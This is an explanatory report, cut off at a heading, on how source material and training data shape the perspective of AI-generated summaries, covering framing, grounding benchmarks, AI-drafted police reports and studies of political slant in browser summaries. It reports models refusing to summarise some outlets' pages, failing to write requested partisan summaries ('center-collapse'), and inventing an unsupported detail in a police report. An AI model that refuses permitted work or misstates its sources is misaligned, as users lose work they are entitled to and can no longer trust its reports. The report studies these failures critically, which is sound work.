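# How the perspective of source material and training data carries into AI-generated summaries and reports

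## What does it mean for a summary to have a perspective?

An AI summariser is a computer system that takes an article, a transcript, a pile of letters or a research question and returns a summary, an answer or a report. Like anything a person writes, that output has a perspective, a standpoint that shows in what it includes, what it stresses and how it is worded. The perspective comes partly from the text the system condensed, which particular people wrote for their own reasons, and partly from the far larger body of text from which the system learned to write.

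Source material and training data can both affect a summary's perspective without introducing a falsehood. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still give the reader only one side of a dispute, and checking it for errors won't reveal the problem. Explaining how this happens takes some knowledge of how AI systems produce text and of framing, an older idea from the study of news.

### How a language model writes a summary

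At the core of a modern summariser is a language model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as a system that can predict the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To write, the program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and predicts again. (Strictly, the unit is the token, a word or a piece of one.)

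The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers have the model predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. The model learns both facts and associations this way, and nothing in the procedure marks which are knowledge and which are somebody's assumptions. A model that has seen enough text will complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with Virginia Woolf. One that has often seen "The professor said that he" may come to link professors with men, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

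Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes the training data for the company's model Claude Opus 5. It lists public web crawls, licensed and private datasets, some users' conversations, physical texts and material written by other AI models, and puts the total at more than ten trillion tokens of text. It does not break the data down by author, country or opinion.

Developers then train the model on hundreds of thousands of requests paired with suitable responses, a step called instruction tuning, and train it further towards the behaviour they want. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the target is the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. A summariser's habits therefore reflect its developer's choices as well as the text it was first trained on.

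A language model needs no extra mechanism to summarise. The user supplies a text and an instruction such as "summarise this in one page", which together form the prompt, the text that the model continues. When a long text is followed by a request for a short version, the most likely continuation is a summary. Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, described in Anthropic's *Glossary*, in which software first fetches documents and passes them to the model with the question. Either way, each new word depends on the prompt, the words already written and what the model learned in training. The basic design has no separate stage that extracts the facts and then words them neutrally.

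### Supplied material and learned knowledge

Supplied material consists of the documents, transcripts or comments that a user gives the system or that the system retrieves. Learned knowledge is what the model can produce from its training alone. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for ordinary users, makes the same distinction.

A model's memory of a book can substitute for the text to a surprising degree. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise 25 classic works in two ways: from the title and author alone, and from the full text with an instruction to ignore anything they remembered. The same two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. On average, the full-text summaries won, whichever model wrote or judged them. But the summaries from memory won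 in most combinations of writer and judge for *Ulysses*, and by a wide margin in some combinations for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The study covered only famous books and models from 2025, and it tested only completeness. Even so, it shows that a fluent and detailed summary doesn't prove that the model drew on the text it was given.

To distinguish a model's own contributions from what it took from the supplied text, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, split the output into single factual statements and checked whether the text entails each one. A statement that fails the check counts as the model's own contribution, whether it is a remembered fact, a guess or a fresh inference. Grounding is the requirement that every statement pass this kind of check, and developers use it to train and grade summarisers. A grounded summary can still repeat the errors or one-sidedness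 of its source.

### Framing, and the choice among true facts

Journalism researchers studied accurate but one-sided texts long before AI produced them. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) provides a definition that researchers on AI summaries still cite. Framing means selecting some parts of a subject and making them "more salient" (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) than the rest, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. A writer can make a fact salient by placing it prominently or repeating it. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which presented civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and endorsed US support for the other side.

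An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows how much salience alone can affect people's choices. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the description said that 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose the same programme. Both descriptions are true, but each states only half of the outcome and leaves the reader to work out the rest. Entman concluded that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes, and that one frame can dominate a story even when reporters follow the rules of objectivity and include opposing facts.

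*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of bias that readers can mark in a text: lexical bias, which comes from loaded words, and informational bias, which comes from including tangential, speculative or background details that tend to sway the reader's opinion of someone in the story. Annotators marked both kinds in coverage of 100 news events, each reported by Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Of the 1,727 biased passages they marked, 1,249 were informational. For example, when Democratic presidential candidates were calling for the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, Fox added that several of them were using petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. The annotators marked that detail as bias against the Democrats, though they would have found it harmless in an article about campaigning.

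Informational bias is hard to pin down for the same reason. Two annotators who marked passages separately agreed poorly, scoring 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled many disputes by checking whether another outlet had reported the same detail. Marking passages also misses facts that the writer left out. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) count omission as informational bias too, and judge each fact against what outlets of other political leanings reported. They observe that the bias can consist entirely of accurate claims.

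*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares two one-sentence summaries of the same BBC story. The human-written one cites a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had gone on sale in South Africa as burgers and sausages. The machine-written one describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both can be consistent with the facts, but the second tells the reader how serious the matter is before saying what happened. Pastorino and Moosavi note that the usual tests of summaries, for factual accuracy, coherence and coverage of the main content, largely miss this kind of shift.

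### Four routes into the output

Suppose a council asks an AI to summarise 100 letters about closing a road. Seventy come from shopkeepers, who object. Twenty come from cyclists, who approve, ten from disabled residents, who approve with conditions, and none from bus passengers.

Suppose a council receives 100 letters about a proposed closure. One accurate summary is "Seventy of the 100 letters oppose the closure." Another is "Cyclists support the closure, and so do disabled residents if the council meets their conditions." A councillor who read only the first would expect a different decision from one who read only the second. A summary's perspective can come from what the source material contains, what the summariser keeps, how it words what it keeps, and what it adds from training.

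The source material comes first because it limits every later step. If no bus passenger wrote a letter, even a perfect summary of the letters will leave out how the closure would affect people who travel by bus. Likewise, the count of seventy reflects who writes to the council and may be a poor guide to what the town thinks. News articles have the same problem in their quotations. Fan and colleagues found that nearly half of the informational bias in the articles they studied was in quotations, so a summariser that reports a quotation correctly also inherits the outlet's choice of whom to quote.

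Then the summariser has to leave out most of its material. A three-sentence summary about the road could omit the ten disabled residents, or count them among thirty supporters without mentioning the conditions they attached to their support. What gets included can depend on position as well as importance. Tao and colleagues gave six models up to 50 short factual sentences on a topic and found that the answers drew most on the first quarter of the input and least on the last. Shuffling the sentences barely changed the pattern, which suggests that position itself had an effect. So putting the shopkeepers' letters on top of the pile could affect the summary, although the test used encyclopaedia facts rather than opinions, and models from 2024 and 2025.

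Word choice can also slant the material that a summary keeps. A summary can say that the shopkeepers "warn", "fear" or "claim" that they will lose trade, and the verb affects how credible their forecast sounds. This is the easiest kind of slant to fix, since an editor can often replace a loaded word and keep the meaning. A missing condition is harder to fix because the editor has to know that the source included it.

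Finally, the model may add claims that are not in the letters, drawing on the many texts about roads, shops and cyclists in its training data. It might write that shops in other towns gained customers after similar closures, a claim that appears in no letter and leans towards approval. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, roughly 30 per cent of the statements in the answers had no support in the supplied sentences, and for two models built to reason step by step the share was nearer 45 per cent. The risk for the council is probably lower, because the experiment used an open question ("With this information, tell me about" a topic), which encourages additions, and stricter instructions reduced the share. *Task Matters* (2025) also reports that conflicts between what a model learned in training and the supplied text have little effect on tasks that need little outside knowledge, and condensing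 letters needs relatively little.

A grounding check would catch the sentence about other towns, but it would miss the absent bus passengers and the dropped conditions, and it would probably accept "warn" as readily as "claim". Training can add material to a summary, and it also influences which points the model treats as central and which verb it uses to report a worried shopkeeper's view. The four routes are best treated as places to look for differences between the letters and the summary, each with its own remedy, rather than as separate mechanisms inside the model.

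### When a perspective belongs in the summary

A legal brief argues for one party, so a summary that gave equal room to the opponent's case would misreport it. In *P^3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue that a faithful news summary should likewise keep the author's point of view along with the facts, and that neutralising it is a kind of error. They used a program to label articles and their summaries as left, centre or right. The summary's label differed from the article's in more than half of cases, both for the systems of that time and for the human-written summaries that developers had been using as examples of good practice. Some of these differences may be labelling errors, since a short summary gives the program little text to work with.

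Newer summarisers seem more likely to soften a slant than to exaggerate it, according to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026). The title presents this as an improvement, but by the standard of Liu and colleagues it is a failure to represent the author. The disagreement is about what a summary is for. Both aims appear in the grading guide used in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of summaries that combine several news reports. Under that guide, a summary should give comparable space to different political viewpoints and also keep the original sentiment towards the people and organisations in the story. A summariser can do both when the reports are balanced, but it has to choose when its only source is one partisan article.

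Unlike the lawyer, the council wants help with a decision. Giving shopkeepers, cyclists and disabled residents equal space would hide that most letters object. Dividing the space in proportion to the letters would leave disabled residents with a tenth of the page, though they may have the most at stake. Measures of fairness differ on which division is fairer. Either version could be an honest account of the letters if it kept the conditions and named the groups, but the council would be wrong to publish it as the view of everyone who uses the road.

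## Why does a summariser leave out views that its material lacks?

If no bus passengers wrote to the council, a summary of the letters will probably leave out their views. A language model could use what it learned in training to write a plausible paragraph about what passengers think. When the task is to summarise, however, the material in the prompt steers the model away from adding such a paragraph, and developers train and test models to avoid it. The paragraph would also be a guess, because nothing the model has received records what passengers in that town think.

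### How the letters steer each word

Call the supplied material X, the instruction Q and the output Y, made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on. Because the model writes one word at a time, the probability of a whole summary is a product:

p(Y | X, Q) = p(y₁ | X, Q) × p(y₂ | y₁, X, Q) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X, Q) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The model's weights, the numbers set in training, determine every factor in the product and stay the same while the model writes.

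Suppose a model is summarising a set of letters, seventy of them from shopkeepers, and has written "Most of the letters came from". The seventy letters make "shopkeepers" a very likely next word. Without the letters, the model might give "bus passengers", which is just as grammatical, a fairly high probability. Nothing in the prompt raises that probability, and the instruction to summarise lowers it, because most example summaries repeat what is in the longer text. Once the summary opens with shopkeepers, it will tend to go on to parking and deliveries, and a turn to bus timetables becomes less likely with each sentence.

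This is only a tendency. Models also add things, as Tao and colleagues found with their open questions, and some sentences in ordinary news summaries go beyond the source.

### What grounding tests reward

Developers strengthen the tendency by training and grading models for grounding. They measure grounding with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A prominent one is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024 and revised a year later. Each task gives the model a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer only from the document. Other language models judge the answers. They first reject any answer that doesn't address the request, so a model can't score well with short, evasive replies. Then they check whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The score is the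 share of answers that pass, averaged over the judges.

Under that rule, adding "Bus passengers are likely to face longer journeys" would make the whole summary of the council's letters fail, even if the prediction is right, but leaving the passengers out would not be penalised. This strictness is justified because a reader can't tell a correct addition from an invented one just by reading it, and someone who asks for a summary of documents usually wants to know what is in them.

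A grounded summary can point out a gap. The sentence "None of the letters came from a bus passenger" ought to pass a grounding check, because a judge can confirm it by reading the letters. But the scoring gives no extra credit for pointing out the gap, so training towards the score does little to teach a model the habit. The idea of mentioning bus passengers also has to come from outside the letters, either from the model's learned knowledge or from the council's instruction.

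Tools advertised as working only from a user's own documents apply the same standard through their instructions and design. The instructions typically limit the model to the attached documents and require it to say when they don't contain the answer. Many of these tools also cite a source for each statement. Axon, a US company that sells body cameras, Tasers and software to police, released one called Lead Lock in July (Axon, 2026). Investigators ask it about the evidence in a case, and it links every response to the original recording or document. It can also flag inconsistencies between two statements in the file, but if nobody took a statement from a third witness, it has no account from that witness to compare or cite.

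### A limit from information theory

Even if a developer dropped the standard and let the summariser add whatever seemed relevant, the summariser couldn't report what this town's passengers think. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory, makes this point precise. Its application to summaries is this report's own and does not come from research on summarisers.

Let V be the viewpoint content in question, for example whether most of the town's bus passengers favour or oppose the closure. X is the pile of letters and Y the summary, as before. I(V;Y), the mutual information between V and Y, measures how much reading the summary reduces a reader's uncertainty about the passengers' view, on average. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. I(V;X) is the same measure for someone who reads all the letters. If V can affect Y only by way of X,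 with the model's weights fixed, then

I(V;Y) ≤ I(V;X)

In words, the summary can't tell a reader more about the passengers than the letters do.

The proof is short. One can split up what the letters and the summary together reveal about V in two ways, and both must give the same total:

I(V;X) + I(V;Y | X) = I(V;Y) + I(V;X | Y)

The term I(V;Y | X) is what the summary would add about the passengers for someone who already knows the letters. It is zero because the summary has no other source on the passengers. The term I(V;X | Y) is what the letters would add for someone who has read only the summary, so it measures what the summariser lost. Because this second term can't be negative, I(V;Y) can't be larger than I(V;X).

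Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the passengers are equally likely to be for or against, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the letters contain no clue to the passengers' view, I(V;X) is zero and so is I(V;Y), however capable the model. Now suppose one shopkeeper mentions what customers who come by bus think, and such remarks match the real majority view three times in four. The letters then carry about 0.19 bits about V. If the summariser drops the remark half the time, regardless of which view it reports, the summary carries about 0.09 bits.

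The model can't overcome this limit by guessing from general knowledge. It may write that passengers will worry about longer journeys, and it may be right. But it would have written the same sentence if the passengers in this town were delighted, so the council can't use the sentence to tell which is true. The limit rises if there is a new path from V to Y. For example, if the council pastes in a survey of passengers, or the software finds one on the web, the survey becomes part of X. Even then, the theorem sets only an upper limit, and the summary can still leave out a view that is in the material.

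### Public arguments and private knowledge

For a well-known public debate, the condition behind the theorem doesn't hold. If the council asks for a summary of one newspaper column against congestion charges, the model can set out the usual arguments for them, about traffic, air quality and bus speeds, without any help from the column, because those arguments appeared many times in its training data. An instruction such as "summarise the column, then list separately the main arguments it leaves out" would probably produce a fair list, though the list would carry whatever slant the training data had.

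Training cannot give a model accounts or opinions that nobody recorded. A bystander may see how a fight started and leave before the police arrive, and if nobody writes down what the bystander saw, no model can learn it. The same is true of a resident's opinion if nobody asks for it. A model can write a convincing witness statement or resident's letter, but a court or council that relied on it would be relying on something the model made up.

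Many cases fall in between. The local bus users' group may have published its position on an earlier closure, and a model may have learned it in training. That position could be worth including with its date and origin, but it isn't evidence of what the group thinks about the present plan. Before relying on a model to supply a missing view, it helps to ask whether anybody had written that view down before training ended, and whether they were writing about this event.

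### What goes into an AI-drafted police report

The distinction is harder to maintain for police reports, because they concern particular events and often draw on a single recording. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson points out that a report is often the only official record of an incident. It can affect the charge, detention before trial, the plea bargain and the sentence.

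Axon's Draft One is the most prominent product that drafts these reports with a language model. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of about 200 to 800 words. The software can also suggest details to add, which the officer types or dictates. By default, the draft is in the first person, as the officer's own account.

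Axon's Draft One works from speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One doesn't process the video, and Axon's current guide still lists only transcripts, dictation and typed text as inputs. (Some rival products do analyse video.) If a man silently raises his hands, the video shows the gesture, but the draft will omit it unless somebody describes it aloud or adds it later.

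Axon therefore advises officers to say aloud what they see and what they are deciding, on the way to a call, at the scene and afterwards. It also advises them to repeat what people say to them, because the camera's microphone picks up its wearer best. This makes the drafts fuller, but it adds material from one side. Suppose an officer says "he's reaching for something" while a man pulls up his trousers. The officer's interpretation goes into the transcript, but the model never receives the video that might contradict it.

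The arrested person's account can reach the draft only if they speak while the camera is recording, loudly and clearly enough for the microphone. The transcription software then has to get the words right, and Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, notes that speech recognition makes more errors with African American English. According to the user guide, officers should translate other languages aloud, and the draft will use their translation, although Axon claims in its *Draft One Product Card* that the software supports mixed English and Spanish. The model also has to interpret the words correctly. EFF asks what happens when somebody says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. The draft might present it as agreement, or even as a confession.

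Someone who stays silent, is unconscious or explains things only to a lawyer the next day contributes nothing to the transcript. The officer can add details when the draft is made, but the arrested person cannot.

### Gaps and inventions in the drafts

When the audio lacks something a report needs, Draft One inserts a bracketed prompt, and the officer can't submit the report until the prompt is gone. This shows that a summariser can mark a gap instead of filling it. But Draft One marks only the kinds of gap its designers planned for, and the officer decides what goes in.

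The model can also fill a gap without marking it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University that generated police reports with three kinds of AI technology. In an assault case, the input recorded that the victim did not go to a medical facility, but not why. The generated report stated that the victim had refused to go. Refusal is a common reason, so the sentence sounds natural, but the input doesn't mention a refusal. A grounding check should catch this error.

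It might not catch the opposite kind of error, in which the model, in a sense, sticks too closely to its material. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report described an officer turning into a frog because the body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The transcript did contain talk of a frog. If the film had been a crime film, the error would have been harder to spot. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a sergeant who said the incident taught the department the importance of correcting the drafts.

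An Axon executive told prosecutors, in a webinar that Stanley cites, "We turn off all the creativity, so that it sticks to the facts." This probably refers to temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. A low temperature makes drafts more predictable, but it can't make the most likely word true or recover anything the microphone didn't pick up.

### Can the officer's review make up for it?

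Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that the software can deprive the courts of a source of evidence. An officer's memory and a recording are separate accounts of an incident, and each can expose errors in the other. If the report only reworks the recording, the courts have one account instead of two, and the summary may alter what the officer remembers. The recording may also contain background speech that the officer didn't notice at the time but that could justify a search afterwards. Stanley wants officers to give their own account before they see any recording or draft.

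Axon responds that Draft One produces a first draft and that the officer remains responsible for the report. Before submitting or copying it, the officer types their name under a statement confirming that they have reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify. Police departments can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as ones about highly trained squirrels, which the officer has to find and delete. They can also require changes to between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. By default, the software does not draft reports on felonies or arrests, though Axon executives have said that many agencies were turning those restrictions off.

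How well this works depends on whether officers notice realistic errors. The Carnegie Mellon researchers gave experienced officers prewritten reports that contained inventions, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and the officers hadn't been trained to edit AI text, so officers in a well-run department might do better. But planted squirrels are much easier to notice than a plausible false detail such as the knife. Careful checking also takes time, and the product's main selling point is that it saves time. A randomised trial in one department found that officers with the software finished their reports no faster than those without it.

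Even perfect editing would do little to supply a missing account. In the default statement, officers confirm that the report matches "my recollection of the reported events". An officer can meet that standard and still leave out what the arrested person would have said. This was also true of police reports before AI, and a transcript may well preserve more of a suspect's words than an officer would have remembered, though none of these studies compares the two. Stanley's alternative, in which the officer dictates an account and software transcribes and tidies it, would keep the officer's memory separate from the recording but wouldn't add anyone else's account.

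The summariser's prompt also matters, and outsiders can't read it. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026), Stanley points out that Axon sells Tasers, drones and licence-plate readers as well as the software that describes incidents involving them. Axon could use an undisclosed prompt to play down a product's part in an incident. Stanley doubts that any company is doing this yet, and argues only that the motive and opportunity exist.

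### What police must keep and disclose

Until recently, nobody could check a finished report against the AI's draft. EFF found in 2025 that Axon's Draft One deleted the draft when the officer closed the window, leaving no record of which sentences came from the AI. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

State law has since changed that for some departments. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) describes federal AI rules as largely voluntary, which leaves the main duties to the states. Utah acted first. Since 7 May 2025, its *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025) has required an AI-assisted report to carry a disclaimer and its author's certification that they reviewed it for accuracy. The act doesn't require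 police to keep the draft.

Section 13663 of the California Penal Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further. The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign to verify the facts. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also log who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement.

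The version of Draft One that EFF described could not have met the California rule. Axon scheduled a December 2025 release for an option to keep original drafts, and linked the option to the new legislation. It is off by default, so departments outside California have to choose to turn it on. It saves only the first, unedited draft. It does not store the details an officer dictates or types for the draft, although the log shows whether there were any. If a sentence in a saved draft has no basis in the transcript, a defence lawyer may be unable to tell whether it came from the officer or the model.

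Objections remain on both sides of the disclosure question. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have refused to accept any AI-assisted narratives. Their memo cites an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Ferguson, in an essay that FlaglerLive carried in May 2026, welcomes the California law but doubts that transparency is enough. More than 95 per cent of US criminal cases end in plea bargains, so in many cases nobody will check the report against the recording. Neither the Utah act nor the California law requires police to seek the arrested person's account before the officer signs the report.

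## How much of a single article's slant survives in its summary?

Most summaries of slanted news articles are still slanted, but a sizeable minority are milder or neutral. Researchers can measure this more easily for news than for police reports because they can compare each summary with the original article.

Suppose a rater scores an article and its summary from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), with 0 for neutral. If both score 1, the summary has inherited the article's slant. If the article scores 1 and the summary 0, the summariser has softened the slant. If the article scores 0 and the summary 1, the summariser has added one. Telling these cases apart requires scores for both texts, but some studies have scores only for the summary.

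### What three browsers did to the news

The largest study to score both is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, a July 2026 audit of the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Researchers in Warsaw and California sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets: five left-leaning, such as MSNBC, five centrist, such as Reuters, and five right-leaning, such as Fox News. A script opened each article in each browser and asked for the default summary. All three browsers returned usable summaries for 13,777 articles, or 41,331 summaries in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored every article and summary on the five-point scale.

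The sample contains little of the most partisan writing. The researchers dropped Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Among the remaining articles, GPT-5.2 rated only 15 as far left and 199 as far right, so the results mostly concern moderate slant.

The summaries were largely accurate. Another model, GPT-5.5, split them into sentences and checked each sentence against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8 per cent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The other 14.7 per cent were unverifiable, meaning the article neither confirmed nor contradicted them. A human annotator classified 144 unverifiable sentences and found pure inventions in only eight. More often, the summariser had credited a claim to the wrong people (40 sentences) or read too much into the article (37).

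Both of those errors can change a summary's perspective. In one article, a rights advocate said that about 200 immigration agents would carry out pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago. The summary attributed the claim to advocates and local officials, which makes it sound better established. Another article reported that a list of removed books seemed to come from a keyword search. The summary added "rather than academic merit", a criticism that the article had only implied. However, accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics.

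Averaged over the three browsers, 28.3 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 per cent of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary. About seven in ten slanted articles did not. Neutral articles got neutral summaries 94.7 per cent of the time. The browsers differed a good deal:

| | Left-leaning texts | Neutral texts | Right-leaning texts | Left-leaning articles with a less slanted summary | Right-leaning articles with a less slanted summary |
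|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 | | |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 | 34% | 53% |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 | 30% | 28% |
| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 | 21% | 19% |

Edge roughly halved the number of right-leaning texts. Comet gave 19 per cent of the right-leaning articles a less slanted summary, but it moved a similar number of other articles to the right, so the total stayed almost the same.

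Labelling errors alone could produce a pattern like Comet's. In a check on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human rater on ideology 80 per cent of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other. If a rater mislabels borderline texts at random, some articles will seem to lose a slant and others to gain one, while the totals barely change. The large drop in Edge is much harder to explain this way.

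The meaning of "less slanted" depends on the scoring instructions, which tell GPT-5.2 to judge the writer's framing, tone and evaluative language and to disregard views the writer only quotes or describes. A column that argues against a tax rise would count as right-leaning, but a summary of it that begins "The author argues" could count as neutral, even if it gives only the column's case. The instructions do list missing perspectives as a sign of bias, but GPT-5.2 scores each text without the reports from other outlets that helped Fan and colleagues' annotators settle disputes. A neutral score is therefore better evidence of neutral wording than of a neutral selection of facts.

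### Why praise for Republicans faded most

The browser audit also scored each text as positive, neutral or negative towards each of the two main US parties. The summary was more neutral than the article for 41.2 per cent of the 835 articles favourable to Republicans, but for only 22.6 per cent of the 4,203 critical of them. For Democrats, the two shares were nearly equal, at 34.9 per cent of favourable articles and 33.3 per cent of critical ones.

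After reading 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries, the researchers attributed at least part of this apparent bias against Republicans to how journalists write. Praise tends to come through upbeat framing, selective emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summariser can easily drop. Criticism is more often the substance of the article, and a summary of a report about a failed policy has to mention the failure. The researchers also noticed that criticism of Republicans tended to fill whole articles, while criticism of Democrats was often a secondary theme in articles that favoured Republicans. The scores are consistent with this, as 27 per cent of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, compared with 14 per cent of anti-Republican articles that were also pro-Democratic.

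The explanation also fits the Democratic figures. Summarisers can easily drop praise of Democrats because it is in the framing, and criticism of Democrats because it is often a side theme, so the two rates are similar. But 20 articles is a small sample, and the researchers chose them to explain a result they already had.

The way journalists write also cannot explain why browsers summarised the same articles differently. In Edge, 53 per cent of pro-Republican articles got a more neutral summary, against 40 per cent in Chrome and 31 per cent in Comet. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it introduced the summary as neutral for 6.6 per cent of pro-Republican articles and only 1.9 per cent of pro-Democratic ones. The researchers accept that Edge may have a real bias towards toning down pro-Republican content.

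### Slant that the article didn't have

When the summary of a neutral article had a slant, it was usually the slant of the article's outlet. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9 per cent got a right-leaning summary and 1 per cent a left-leaning one. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6 per cent got a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one. Perhaps these articles had a faint slant that became easier to see in a short text. Or the model may have identified the outlet and produced a summary with the slant associated with it.

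Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the second possibility by changing only the outlet's name on each article. They had models summarise 450 articles under the names of nine outlets, including the *Guardian*, BBC News and Breitbart News. Software then marked whether each summary treated the people and organisations in it positively, negatively or neutrally. Adding an outlet's name changed the share of neutral mentions by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

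Those averages ignore direction, so they don't show that summaries moved towards the named outlet's politics. Some of the change may also be ordinary variation, since the models' word choice was slightly random. A related task, in which the models rated an article's politics instead of summarising it, gives better evidence on direction. The ratings moved towards the outlet's known leaning, and invented, political-sounding outlet names had a similar effect. In one of the two collections of articles, ratings moved most for articles without a strong slant of their own. Park and Kim's results therefore make the outlet's name a plausible cause of the drift in the browsers, though nobody has repeated the browser test with the names removed.

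Shortening a text can also add emotion to it. The browsers toned down 56.1 per cent of articles that expressed anger, but 11.7 per cent of articles that expressed no fear had summaries that did. The audit attributed this mostly to the loss of context and hedging. An MSNBC article discussed a promise to send Americans cheques from government savings over 20 paragraphs, with detailed arithmetic and quotes from both sides. The summaries opened by stating flatly that the cheques were almost certainly not coming. Another article began with the news that a fire was under control and then described how it started. The summaries put the events in chronological order, beginning with the outbreak, and scored as more fearful.

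There is weaker evidence that summaries consistently add a partisan slant. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024, *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*) had language models summarise 20,344 articles on five divisive US issues and found a pro-Democratic tendency, strongest on gun control. In the 2026 browsers, the direction depended on the topic. Summaries of neutral immigration articles shifted left five times as often as right, but summaries on guns shifted right overall, the opposite of the earlier result. Because the studies used different models and measures, the difference doesn't show that a particular bias has reversed, but the rightward shift on guns makes a uniform leftward push unlikely in these browsers.

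### A pull towards the centre, even on request

Some models write centrist summaries even when a user asks for partisan ones. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles under four instructions: to be faithful to the article, or to write from the left, the centre or the right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary left, centre or right.

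All nine models produced a centrist summary at least 89 per cent of the time when asked for one. When asked for a left-leaning summary, xAI's Grok 4 succeeded 95 per cent of the time and GPT-5 89 per cent, but DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded only 52 per cent of the time and Qwen 3 only 12 per cent. Right-leaning summaries were harder for all nine. Grok 4 succeeded 83 per cent of the time, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 60 per cent each, and none of the four smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, more than 17 per cent. The failed summaries were mostly centrist and rarely had the opposite slant, a pattern Kennedy and colleagues call "center-collapse".

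They suggest that safety training makes models cautious about partisan language, and that Grok 4 is an exception because xAI puts more weight on avoiding needless refusals. They didn't test this explanation, and the smaller models may instead be worse at writing in a partisan voice.

The instruction to be faithful is closest to ordinary use. With it, the summary's label matched the article's in only 38 to 44 per cent of cases, when guessing would give 33 per cent. This is weak evidence that summarising removes nearly all of the slant, because the articles' labels come from a collection that, according to Park and Kim, labels whole outlets. A plain report of a court ruling counts as left-leaning if a left-leaning outlet published it, and a faithful summary of that report could match the label only by luck.

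Gemini 3 Pro also mislabelled many of the original articles. In another part of the study it labelled 12,000 of them, and its score for agreement beyond chance was 0.205, equivalent to about 47 per cent correct. If that rate also holds for the 1,000 articles in the summary test, summarising lowered the match by only 3 to 9 percentage points, and most of the mismatch existed before summarising.

The partisan requests are better evidence of a pull to the centre, because Gemini 3 Pro detected the slant in nearly all of Grok 4's left-leaning summaries and could presumably have detected it in the others. But these requests test whether a model can produce a slant on demand, and a model that fails at that might still preserve the slant of a partisan column it summarises quite well.

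### Framed more often than human summaries

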